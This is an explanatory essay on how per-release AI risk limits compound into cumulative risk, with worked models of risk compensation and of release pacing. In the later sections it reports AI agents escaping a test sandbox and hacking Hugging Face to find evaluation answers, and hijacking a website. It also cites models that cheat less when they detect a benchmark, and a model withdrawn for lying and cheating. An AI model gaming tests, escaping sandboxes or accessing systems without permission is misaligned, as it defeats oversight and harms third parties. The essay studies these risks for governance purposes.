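# Risk per AI release and risk in total when safety gains are spent on speed

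## Risk per decision and risk in total

Before each release, an AI developer can estimate the chance that the model will lead to a catastrophe, and go ahead only if the estimate is no higher than the maximum it will accept. This standard limits the risk of each release but not the total risk of all releases. Even if the developer applies the same standard every time and never breaks it, the chance that at least one release leads to a catastrophe rises with every model it releases.

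Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that, under their own frameworks, companies building the most capable general-purpose models accept risks one by one, and that criteria for total risk are often absent or only implicit. This omission matters more once a developer gets better at safety, because the developer can then either release the same models on the same dates at lower risk, or keep the risk of each release the same and move faster. Whether moving faster raises or lowers total risk is disputed, and much of the dispute comes from people measuring risk in different units.

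### The terms

Per-decision risk is the probability that one decision, usually the release of one model, leads to catastrophe. Cumulative risk, or total risk, is the probability of a catastrophe at any point in the dangerous period, which is the time when AI could cause a catastrophe and reliable protection does not yet exist. Exposure is the amount of risky activity, measured in releases, deployed systems, tasks run or years. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A risk tolerance is the highest risk a decision-maker will accept. It is ambiguous without a unit, since "at most 1%" could refer to a release, a year or the entire period.

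Definitions of catastrophe differ somewhat. The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models proposals to slow the leading AI companies, defines it as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines it as an event that kills everyone or permanently brings global welfare down to about zero. The arithmetic is the same for both because either event can happen only once.

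### How small risks compound

Let *p* be the risk of a single decision. The chance of getting through it safely is 1 − *p*. If the decisions are independent and equally risky, the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the cumulative risk is whatever remains:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.1%, or one in a thousand, the total grows as follows.

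| Decisions | Simple sum of the risks | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | about 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |

Adding up the separate risks gives nearly the right total for a short series of decisions but overestimates it for a long one, because a catastrophe at the 200th decision means that the 201st never takes place. The total risk passes one half at the 693rd decision and approaches certainty if the series never stops.

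The same calculation works with time in place of decisions. Gan's example is a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and gives a probability of catastrophe within the year of about 11%. When the hazard varies, one can draw it as a curve against time and take the area under the curve, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call *X*. Then:

cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−*X*)

Here exp(−*X*), the probability of survival, is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*X*. For small risks the two formulas agree closely, and *X* is roughly *n* times *p*. Unlike a probability, the area *X* can be larger than one. For example, an *X* of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

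The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, also used an annual risk of one in a thousand. It applied the figure to human extinction when working out how much to discount the future. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), this amounts to a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, the same number as in the table's middle row. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that the same annual risk gives a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years, and a less than one in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years.

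The risk per release need not stay constant, though. If the first release carries a risk of 0.1% and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, an endless series of releases has a total risk of only about 0.2%. More generally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the long-run chance of survival is above zero only if the area under the hazard curve is finite. A hazard that settles at any constant level above zero, however small, gives an infinite area, so the hazard has to fall towards zero fast enough to keep the area finite.

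The table treats releases as independent, but models that share a training method or a hidden flaw are not. The value of *p* is also uncertain, because nobody can measure a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe by counting catastrophes. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord said that pinning down even a 1% chance might take a thousand trials with ten bad outcomes among them, and that no such record can exist for dangers that allow no second chance. The figure therefore has to come from judgement, which can be wrong. Bostrom notes in the 2013 article that when an analysis yields a very small probability, the chance that the analysis contains a crucial flaw may be much greater. If a developer assesses a release's risk at 0.1%, but there is a 2% chance that the assessment is badly mistaken and the real risk is 10%, the overall risk is about 0.3%, three times the developer's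 estimate.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes "period risk", the risk in each century, from cumulative risk, and criticises writers who value safety work by its effect on the cumulative figure. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving for a billion years, the risk per century would have to fall to the order of one in a million, whereas common estimates for this century are 15 to 20%. A seemingly tiny change in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous change in the risk of every century, and most of those centuries are far beyond the reach of anyone alive now. This objection is sound for a billion years, but it is much weaker for a dangerous period of years or a few decades, when the same companies and governments will make many of the decisions. It still applies in part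 to these shorter periods, because a developer controls only its own releases and not those of its rivals.

### State risk and transition risk

A state risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Asteroids are the usual example. The reference entry *State vs. step risk* points out that without any means of deflecting asteroids, one of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from taking a step, and does not depend on how long the wait before it is. For example, an extra month on the waiting list does not add to the danger of a surgical operation itself.

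The distinction appears to come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though the entry cites a passing mention by Nick Beckstead a year earlier. Bostrom used the term "step risk", which Ord called "transition risk" in *The Precipice* (2020). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) illustrates both kinds of risk with a patient who has advanced heart disease. Waiting carries a small risk of a fatal heart attack each day, while bypass surgery carries a much larger risk, but only once.

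AI development carries both state risk and transition risk. In Gan's model, a system already in use may do things its developers never intended, and this state risk accumulates with each month of use. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows adds transition risk, which depends on how much capability is gained rather than how quickly. Slowing down spreads the same advance over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. The argument that a faster passage is safer starts from this asymmetry. While it lasts, a pause stops transition risk from accumulating, but the systems already in use keep adding state risk.

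How the danger divides between the two kinds is largely guesswork. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) fits its model to a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It splits the hazard equally between the two kinds, so either half alone would give a 50% chance of catastrophe. The equal split is a modeling choice that isn't based on observation.

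The boundary also depends on how one describes the event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the arrival of superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds, as a single spike of risk. After it, the total stops rising because either the catastrophe has happened or the new system can prevent all others. Bostrom's 2026 paper also models a single launch, but he acknowledges in a footnote that there may be no such moment, only a long run of advances and deployments. In that case, the risks of many small transitions compound. But if risk follows the capability gained, as Gan assumes, dividing an advance into ten small steps leaves the transition risk unchanged. More releases raise the total when they push capabilities further, or when each release carries some risk regardless of its size.

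### Spending a safety gain on speed

A safety gain is an improvement that would lower risk if releases, deployment and timing stayed the same, but often they change. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Economists call this risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to AI, using the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Because this method makes models more reliable, it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would have.

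In aviation, total accidents rose even as each flight became safer. According to the same essay, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototype, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes altogether. Safety made mass flying possible, and the extra flights brought more accidents. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight without a matching rise in recklessness, because flying as carelessly as possible would gain passengers almost nothing. The essay argues that compensation should be strongest where extra risk still brings a large advantage. It also sets out a model of a single AI company in which safety work can even lower the chance of survival, but it leaves open how large the effect is in practice.

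Spending a safety gain on speed means letting the risk of each decision return to its old level in order to go faster. The speed can take three forms.

A developer that once needed six months of testing to reduce a model's risk to the level the developer accepts now needs three. It releases models twice as often, and each release is as risky as before.

A developer can deploy more systems by running more copies, giving them more tasks or letting them into settings it used to keep closed. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures for a language model as the number of queries times the probability of failure per query. A system that fails once in ten million tasks will fail about a hundred times in a billion. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) names repeated exposure as one reason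 rare failures come to dominate at scale. Most such failures are far from catastrophic, and the count depends heavily on what the tester calls a failure. But if a safeguard halves the failure rate and the developer doubles the number of tasks, the expected number of failures stays the same.

A developer that trusts its safety methods more may build stronger systems sooner, and so bring forward the arrival of transformative AI, which is AI able to change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This can happen without any additional releases. Researchers then have fewer years to prepare for the most dangerous decisions, but the dangerous period may also end sooner.

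The argument assumes that the developer's risk tolerance stays fixed. A real company might keep part of a safety gain as lower risk and use the rest to release faster, or it might become more cautious as its models grow stronger. How companies actually behave is an empirical question that the arithmetic cannot settle.

### What decides the answer

A developer that limits its risk per release can still accumulate risk by making more releases, and one that limits its risk per year can still accumulate it over several years. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading company may incur, with 1% a month as an example. A company that stayed exactly at that cap would run a risk of about 11% over one year and about 45% over five. Three companies at the cap would together run a risk of about 30% in a single year if their hazards simply add,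 even though all three complied throughout. Only a limit on total risk over a stated period would hold the total down whatever the pace.

How speed affects total risk depends on what ends the dangerous period. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* stops counting hazard once AI outperforms top human experts at virtually everything, because it assumes that such a system, still under control, could help make its successors safe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives less reason to expect a definite end. It describes a society in a "state of vulnerability" to its own AI systems, where every change of context brings the same risk again, and it doubts that anyone could reliably prove in advance that the world had become safe. If the danger ends at a certain level of capability, a faster developer gets there sooner and spends less time exposed. But if it ends only after safety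 research that takes a fixed number of years, the same developer fits more releases into those years, each within its risk tolerance.

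## How a fixed tolerance per release or per year changes the total

The premise that a developer holds its risk at a fixed level is less arbitrary than it may look. A company that gets better at safety could keep some of the benefit, but even with no rule about risk, it can end up at the same level every time by weighing what it gains from a more capable system against what it could lose. *Notes on risk compensation*, by the economist Philip Trammell, shows how this happens in a model with a single company.

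### One company, one decision

In the model, the company decides how capable a system to deploy. Capability, *C*, covers how powerful the system is, how widely the company deploys it, or both. Zero on this scale stands for the most capable system that carries no risk at all. *S* is the amount of safety work, and people outside the company do all of it before the company makes its choice. The system then either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. The chance that it is safe is:

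survival = exp(−*C*/*S*)

More capability lowers this number and more safety work raises it. If both double, it stays the same.

A catastrophe is worth zero to the company. Without a catastrophe, its payoff is *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value it places on a world that has no risky AI. If *k* is zero, people at the company think such a world would be as bad as a catastrophe. If *k* is positive, they would prefer that world to a catastrophe, and Trammell presumes this case is more typical.

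The company chooses the *C* that makes exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*) as large as possible. A little more capability raises the payoff in the proportion 1/(*C* + *k*), and lowers the chance of surviving to enjoy it in the proportion 1/*S*. It pays to keep adding capability until the two proportions are equal, which happens when:

*C* = *S* − *k*

If *S* is smaller than *k*, the company stays at zero. Otherwise, putting this choice into the first formula gives a survival chance of exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*)).

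With *k* at zero, the chance of survival is exp(−1), or 37%, whatever the value of *S*, because the company doubles capability when safety work doubles. With *k* at 1, extra safety work lowers the chance of survival. At *S* = 2 the company chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. At *S* = 4 it chooses 3, and the chance falls to 47%. If it had kept capability at 1, the chance would have risen to 78%. The company is still better off by its own reckoning, because its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if *k* is negative, meaning that the company would prefer a catastrophe to a world without risky AI.

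Trammell explains the result with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. When better farming makes carrots cheaper, she buys more carrots, but whether she also buys more potatoes depends on her tastes. In the AI model, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. Safety work lets the company have more capability at the same chance of survival, just as cheaper carrots let the shopper buy more carrots and the same amount of potatoes. A company with a positive *k* treats capability and survival as partial substitutes, so it responds to safety work by choosing more capability and a lower chance of survival.

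A company with *k* at zero behaves like a developer with a fixed tolerance per decision. It accepts a 63% risk every time and turns all safety work into capability. With *k* at 1, the risk it accepts rises as safety improves, from 39% to 53% in the example above. A fixed tolerance is thus the middle case, and a developer that weighed costs and benefits in this way might accept more risk than one with a fixed tolerance.

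The percentages come from the shape of the survival curve, not from evidence about AI. In a reply to a comment, Trammell uses another curve, 1 − *C*²/*S*, with which a company whose *k* is zero always ends up with a two-thirds chance of survival, however much safety work is done. Both curves meet a condition the argument needs. After a safety improvement, the company can return to its previous chance of survival by multiplying its capability by some factor, and that factor is the same whatever capability it started with. This condition isn't quite enough by itself. The post also gives *S*/(*C* + *S*) as a curve for which its results hold, but with that curve, once *S* exceeds *k*, the company's payoff grows with every addition to capability, so it never settles on a level of capability.

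### What weakens the effect

In the basic model, a company's gains from more capability have no limit. Real benefits do have a limit, if only because building and running a stronger system costs money, so *Notes on risk compensation* adds an upper limit on *C*. Once the company reaches it, the company can no longer use a safety gain to raise *C*, and further safety work improves the chance of survival as it normally would. With *k* at 1 and a limit of 3, the chances of survival are as follows.

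| Safety work (*S*) | Company keeps *C* at 1 | No upper limit on *C* | Upper limit of 3 on *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 78% | 47% | 47% |
| 6 | 85% | 43% | 61% |
| 8 | 88% | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 97% | 38% | 90% |

In this example, the chance of survival first falls as safety work increases, then recovers, returning to 61% only when safety work has tripled. Trammell thinks the sharp turn at the limit is unrealistic and expects that even a company close to the limit would relax a little whenever its system became safer.

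How much of a safety gain a company gives up for speed therefore depends on how far it is from the limit. Trammell cites studies that found drivers offset safety gains especially strongly in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where driving slightly faster can win a race. His other example is heroin, which causes fewer deaths than alcohol largely because its danger keeps most people away. If chemists made it as safe as alcohol, more people would probably use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does today.

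A law could also impose the limit. Among other options, Trammell suggests a policy that both increases safety work and caps capability. In November 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed that AI companies agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up. These limits would cover only part of what *C* measures, because a company that could not build a smarter system could still deploy its existing one more widely.

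Companies also take time to respond to a safety improvement. Until a company builds something more dangerous because of the improvement, risk is lower with no offset. This delay is one of Trammell's reasons for thinking that compensation is usually only partial, and he adds that measured safety efforts in other fields mostly do help. But the delay also makes compensation hard to measure, because a study that ends after one year will miss any that takes three years.

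A company acts on the risk it perceives, so its mistakes about risk can raise or lower survival. Suppose that *k* is zero and the company believes there has been twice as much safety work as there has. It then chooses twice the capability, and survival is 14% instead of 37%, though further safety work still leaves survival unchanged. Overrating each new improvement is worse, because safety work then lowers survival. If a measure halves *C*/*S* but the company thinks it has cut it to a quarter, the company will quadruple capability, and survival will drop from 37% to 14%. A company that underrates its safety improvements will increase capability by less than they allow, so survival will rise.

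### How much AI companies hold back

This matters only for a company that safety concerns are holding back. When *Notes on risk compensation* appeared in May 2024, a commenter objected that AI companies were showing no meaningful restraint and perhaps never would. If a company is already going as fast as it can, a safety gain cannot make it go faster, so the whole gain goes toward a higher chance of survival. Trammell largely agreed that companies were showing little restraint at the time. He thought this could well change once they could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks, because they would then have a reason to stop well short of what they could build.

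Since then, some companies have started to hold back. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had temporarily slowed its scaling. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended and accept human oversight. A month later, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons.

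The restraint is limited. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or giving models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but rolled back that promise in February 2026. Even so, the 2024 objection no longer fully holds. A training run delayed until researchers find evidence of alignment will start sooner if they find it sooner. In that case the company spends part of the safety gain on speed, though nobody has measured how large a part.

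Competition probably makes risk compensation stronger because, as in a car race, a small lead can be worth a great deal. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, which introduces an interactive model of rival developers, gives risk compensation as one reason a breakthrough in AI safety may not make AI systems safer.

The commenter on Trammell's post gave another argument for safety research. When several developers judge the danger differently, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to press ahead. Much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, so it can restrain that developer even if cautious developers would spend other safety gains on speed. Trammell welcomed the point. Evidence that a system is more dangerous than its developer thought makes the developer slow down, whereas a technique that makes the system safer may lead the developer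 to speed up.

### From one decision to a series

The model covers only one decision. A company that accepted a 63% risk each time would have a 5% chance of getting through three decisions, which is another reason not to read the model's percentages as forecasts.

A company that looks ahead would be somewhat more careful. Suppose that *k* is zero and the company knows it will face two decisions. At the second, it accepts a 63% risk, as before. At the first, it also stands to lose the payoff from the second, which is worth 0.37 × *S* to it and has the same effect as a positive *k*. The company therefore chooses a capability of 0.63 × *S* and accepts a 47% risk. The total risk over both decisions is 80%, compared with 86% for a company that ignores the future. Neither total depends on *S*, so even a company with foresight uses all the safety work to increase capability.

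Real developers make many more than two decisions, presumably at much lower risk. Their total risk depends on how often they release models and what finally ends the danger, both of which a model of one decision leaves out.

### Twenty releases in five years

A hypothetical developer releases four models a year for five years. Each has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk over twenty releases is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%. At the start of the five years, its researchers find a way to halve the risk per release to 0.25%. If nothing else changes, the total falls to 4.9%. These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative, not estimates of the risk of any real model.

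The developer can use the gain in several ways. It can cut back its testing until a release is as risky as it used to be, and use the time saved to release eight models a year. It can also keep testing as thoroughly as before and double the pace by other means, such as hiring more staff, so each release carries the new risk of 0.25%. Or it can stay at four models a year and make each one twice as large an advance over the last, which brings the risk per release back to 0.5%.

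The effect of these choices on total risk depends on how the dangerous period ends. Suppose it ends either at a capability level the developer reaches after twenty ordinary-sized advances, or on a fixed date five years from the start.

| What the developer does | Risk per release | Releases a year | Risk per year | Total if a capability level ends the danger | Total if a fixed date ends the danger |
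|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on without the safety gain | 0.5% | 4 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Keeps the gain as lower risk | 0.25% | 4 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Takes less care and doubles the pace | 0.5% | 8 | 3.9% | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| Takes the same care and doubles the pace | 0.25% | 8 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| Doubles the size of each advance | 0.5% | 4 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

If the danger ends once AI reaches a certain capability level, doubling the pace adds no releases. The developer makes the same twenty releases in two and a half years instead of five, and the total risk depends only on how risky each one is. If it instead doubles the size of each advance, it needs only ten releases, and ten at 0.5% carry almost the same total risk as twenty at 0.25%.

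If the end date is fixed, a developer that doubles its pace can't finish early, so it makes forty releases instead of twenty. If it takes the same care as before, the extra releases cancel the whole safety gain. If it takes less care, the total risk reaches 18.2%, nearly twice what it would have been without the researchers' findings, even though each release still meets the same 0.5% standard.

Nobody knows in advance which of these endings will apply. If both seem equally likely, the expected total is 13.9% for a developer that doubles its pace with less care, and 7.2% for one that doubles its pace with the same care or doubles the size of its advances. Cutting back on care therefore looks like a bad choice, because at best the total is as high as it would have been without the safety gain. The other two options keep all of the gain under one ending and none of it under the other.

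The total never falls below the 4.9% that the developer would get by using the safety gain to lower risk, because the example counts only the risk from releases. It leaves out state risk, which finishing earlier would reduce.

### How sensitive the example is

The result in the table depends on several assumptions, including that the releases are independent, that the risk per release stays constant over time, and that there is only one developer.

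The table's figure for a developer that doubles the size of its advances assumes that risk grows in proportion to size. If doubling the size instead quadrupled the risk, each release would carry a 1% risk, above the developer's 0.5% limit. The largest advance within the limit would be about 1.4 times the ordinary size. The developer would then need about 14 releases to reach the capability level, for a total risk of 6.8%, so it would lose part of the gain even in the more favourable case.

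OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a better-matched pair of changes. The company had concluded that its Astra model was the first to reach the level of cyber capability it calls critical, and it required stronger safeguards for the release. Which row of the table fits best depends on whether such safeguards offset all the added danger or only some of it.

Some safety gains are harder to spend in this way than others. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends work that reduces the risk from a moderately capable system the company was going to deploy anyway, but does not make it much safer to deploy a far stronger system the company is holding back. In the example, such a gain would not allow larger advances, but it could still allow more releases of the ordinary size.

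The developer in the table also reacts at once. If it waits a year before cutting back its testing and doubling its pace, the total on a fixed date is 15.7% instead of 18.2%. It would have to wait about three years and four months for the total to fall to the original 9.5%. A delay that long is possible in fields where habits change slowly, but a company that releases a model every three months will probably respond much sooner.

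Overestimating the safety gain has a large effect on total risk. Suppose the true risk of a release fell only to 0.4%, while the developer believed it had fallen to 0.25%. If the developer then doubled its pace with the same care, it would believe the total risk up to the fixed date was still 9.5%, when it was actually 14.8%. Each release would still be within the 0.5% limit, both by the developer's estimate and in reality, so no single release would reveal the mistake.

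The tolerance might not stay fixed. In Trammell's model with *k* at 1, the company raised *C*/*S* by half when safety work doubled. If the developer loosened its limit in the same proportion, from 0.5% to 0.75% per release, the total risk would be 14% over twenty releases and 26% over forty. In that case the safety gain would raise the total risk even if the danger ended at some capability level.

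### Limits per release, per year and in total

As long as the numbers are small, the total is roughly a product:

total risk ≈ risk per release × releases per year × years

A limit on risk per year doesn't restrict the number of years, and a limit on risk per release restricts neither the number of years nor the pace of releases. Under a limit on total risk, a developer that increases the risk per release, the pace of releases, or the number of years has to reduce at least one of the others.

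In the example, a limit of 0.5% per release permits every case in the table, including the one with a total of 18.2%. Tightening the limit to 0.25% to match the safety gain still allows the developer to offset the whole gain. It can double its pace with the same care, keep each release within the new limit, and still reach a total of 9.5% by the fixed date.

A limit per release also depends on what counts as a release. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Under a limit of 0.5% risk per release, the three models could carry about 1.5% in total if they count as separate releases, but only 0.5% if they count as one. A developer could also split an advance into two smaller releases and use the full limit for each.

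Rules about training have the same weakness when they apply to one run at a time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This may well make each run safer, but it does not limit the number of runs.

A limit of 2% per year restrains speed better than a limit per release, because it rules out doubling the pace with less care, which carries a risk of 3.9% a year. If the danger ends on a known date, a yearly limit also limits the total risk, since 2% a year for five years adds up to at most about 9.6%. Lowering the limit to 1% would then secure the safety gain.

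It fails when the length of the dangerous period depends on what developers do. Suppose the danger ends when a developer reaches a certain capability level, which takes twenty releases, and a chip shortage limits it to two releases a year, so the period lasts ten years. Under the limit of 2% per year, each release may carry a 1% risk, and the total is 18.2%. Under a limit of 1% per year, each release may carry 0.5%, and the total is 9.5%, the same as if there had been no safety gain. A developer eager for speed would not choose this pace, but the chip shortage might force it to, and it could use the higher limit to save money by testing less.

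A yearly limit can also rule out a faster pace that would not raise the total risk. If the danger ends once AI reaches a certain capability level, doubling the pace with the same care raises the risk per year to 2% but leaves the total at 4.9%. A developer under a 1% yearly limit could not do this.

This table gives the highest totals from these examples, first with each limit at its old level and then with it tightened to match the safety gain.

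| Unit of the limit | Old limit | Total it can permit | Tightened limit | Total it can permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per release | 0.5% | 18.2% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| Per year | 2% | 18.2% | 1% | 9.5% |
| Whole dangerous period | 9.5% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Outcomes can be worse than the first two rows show. At four times the original pace and 0.5% risk per release, the total risk by the fixed date would be 33%, and a still faster pace could raise it further.

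Even a limit on total risk does not automatically preserve the safety gain. If the limit stays at 9.5%, the developer may use up the whole gain and finish with the same risk as before, though no more. To keep the benefit, whoever sets the limit has to lower it to 4.9%. A faster pace, larger advances or less testing then cannot offset the gain, provided that the developer obeys the limit and its estimates are right. The developer must also estimate how many releases are still to come, which it cannot know for certain.

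If total risk is capped, the risk permitted per release shrinks as the developer speeds up. A total of 4.9% allows 0.25% per release over twenty releases, but only 0.125% over forty. A developer that wanted to double its pace until a fixed date and still cut the total from 9.5% to 4.9% would therefore need a safety improvement that reduced the risk of each release to a quarter of its original level.

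## How risk adds up across releases and deployed copies

The example of twenty releases in five years treated the risk from each release as independent. In practice, one company's models usually share training methods, data and safety tests, so a flaw in one is probably present in others. This changes both the total risk and how much we can infer from a run of safe releases.

### When releases share a flaw

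Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's training method has a hidden flaw that gives every release a 5% risk of catastrophe. Without the flaw, the releases carry no risk. The first release has a risk of 0.5%, the same as in the earlier example, so a developer with a limit of 0.5% per release would go ahead. The table compares this developer with one whose releases each carry an independent risk of 0.5%.

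| Releases | Total risk, independent releases | Total risk, possible shared flaw | Chance of the flaw if all were safe | Risk of the next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 0.48% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.0% | 6.2% | 0.31% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 6.4% | 3.8% | 0.19% |
| 40 | 18.2% | 8.7% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 9.9% | 0.07% | 0.003% |

Over 40 releases, the total risk from the possible flaw is 8.7%, less than half the 18.2% for independent releases. The total can never exceed 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the flaw doesn't exist, in which case further releases add no risk.

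The last two columns apply to the developer with the possible flaw. Out of 1,000 developers in its position, about 900 have no flaw, and all of them get through 20 releases safely. The other 100 have the flaw, and only about 36 of them get that far. So of the 936 developers with 20 safe releases, 36 have the flaw, or 3.8%. Each release by a developer with the flaw has a 5% chance of going wrong, so the risk from the next release is 5% of 3.8%, or 0.19%. If the releases were independent and their risk were known, the 21st would be as dangerous as the first.

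Releasing faster therefore adds less risk when the risk is mostly shared. Going from 20 releases to 40 raises the total risk from 6.4% to 8.7%, compared with 9.5% to 18.2% when the releases are independent. The result also depends on which kind of safety gain the developer spends on speed. If researchers halve the chance that the flaw exists, the total risk for 40 releases is 4.4%, which is below the 6.4% for 20 releases before the improvement. If they instead halve the danger the flaw poses in each release, the total for 40 releases is 6.4%, so the faster pace has used up the whole gain. Both improvements lower the risk of the first release to 0.25%, so both would meet the same limit on risk per release.

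### Why the reassurance weakens as models improve

The fall to 0.19% depends on the assumption that the 21st release resembles the first twenty. It usually doesn't, because the main reason to release a new model is that it can do more. A flaw that is harmless in a weak model may be dangerous in a strong one.

Suppose the flaw still has a 10% chance of existing, but the risk it causes if it exists grows with capability, from 0.25% in the first release to 5% in the twentieth. Twenty safe releases now reduce the chance that the flaw exists only to 6.1%, because most of them were unlikely to reveal it. The 21st release, at a slightly higher capability again, carries a risk of 0.32%, about thirteen times the first release's 0.025%. If the flaw does nothing below some level of capability, any number of safe releases below that level leaves the chance that it exists at 10%.

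Test results have a related weakness. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before deployment. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described a small experiment in which one line added to the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

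The result comes from one artificial environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a clean test record is weaker evidence that a newer model is safe than it was for an older one. Real use is harder to mistake for a test, so a record of safe deployment is somewhat more informative. But a model with bad aims might behave well while people could easily correct it, so a record from that period would not establish how it would behave later.

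### Small steps and large jumps

Many AI developers would rather release a series of small improvements than one large advance. With small steps, problems can show up while they are still minor, and the developer can fix them before the next release. Small steps can also lower the total risk even if the developer learns nothing between releases. If risk grows with the square of the size of an advance, splitting one advance with a 10% risk into ten equal steps gives each a 0.1% risk, or about 1% in total. If risk is proportional to size, as Gan assumes, splitting the advance does almost nothing by itself to reduce the total risk.

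Learning can make a larger difference. In the shared-flaw example with a constant 5% risk, the developer learned only from the absence of catastrophe. Suppose that a flawed release that doesn't cause a catastrophe also has a 20% chance of causing a visible accident that everyone survives, and that the developer then stops and permanently removes the flaw. The total risk over 40 releases falls from 8.7% to 2.1%, because each flawed release is nearly four times as likely to cause a survivable accident as a catastrophe.

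One such warning came in July, when a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). But a warning can take time to reach the people who could use it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a September Reuters report that first disclosed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring.

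Releasing models faster increases total risk when accidents take time to discover. Suppose each accident in the example is discovered a year after it happens. A developer that releases four models a year puts out four more flawed models in the meantime, and the total risk over 40 releases rises from 2.1% to 3.6%. At eight models a year, it puts out eight more, and the total is 4.7%. Each flawed release is as dangerous as before and the planned number of releases is the same, but the faster developer runs more risk because it learns less between releases.

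Later releases cannot undo some harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or thieves copying a model's parameters. The argument for small steps is therefore good for failures that start small and are noticed quickly, but weak for those that are already catastrophic when anyone first notices them.

Small steps also take time if each one includes a proper check. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes starting the most capable systems in very limited, tightly controlled settings and widening their use only after a thorough safety evaluation at each stage. She accepts that this could lengthen the process. A developer in a hurry could keep the stages but shorten the evaluations, so that deployment would still look gradual but lose much of its safety benefit.

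### Models that stay in circulation

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it when a better one is ready. It can't do this with an open-weights model, whose parameters anyone may download and run, because people keep their copies. If researchers discover a flaw two years later, those copies will still have it.

Suppose a developer releases a model every quarter for five years, and each model in circulation adds a risk of 0.1% per quarter. This is state risk, on top of any risk from the act of release. If each new model replaces the last, only one is in circulation at a time, and the total risk over the five years is 2.0%. If all of them stay in circulation, the number grows from one in the first quarter to twenty in the last, which adds up to 210 model-quarters of exposure and a total risk of 19%. Doubling the pace of releases leaves the total at 2.0% if models are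 replaced, but raises it from 19% to 34% if they all stay in circulation.

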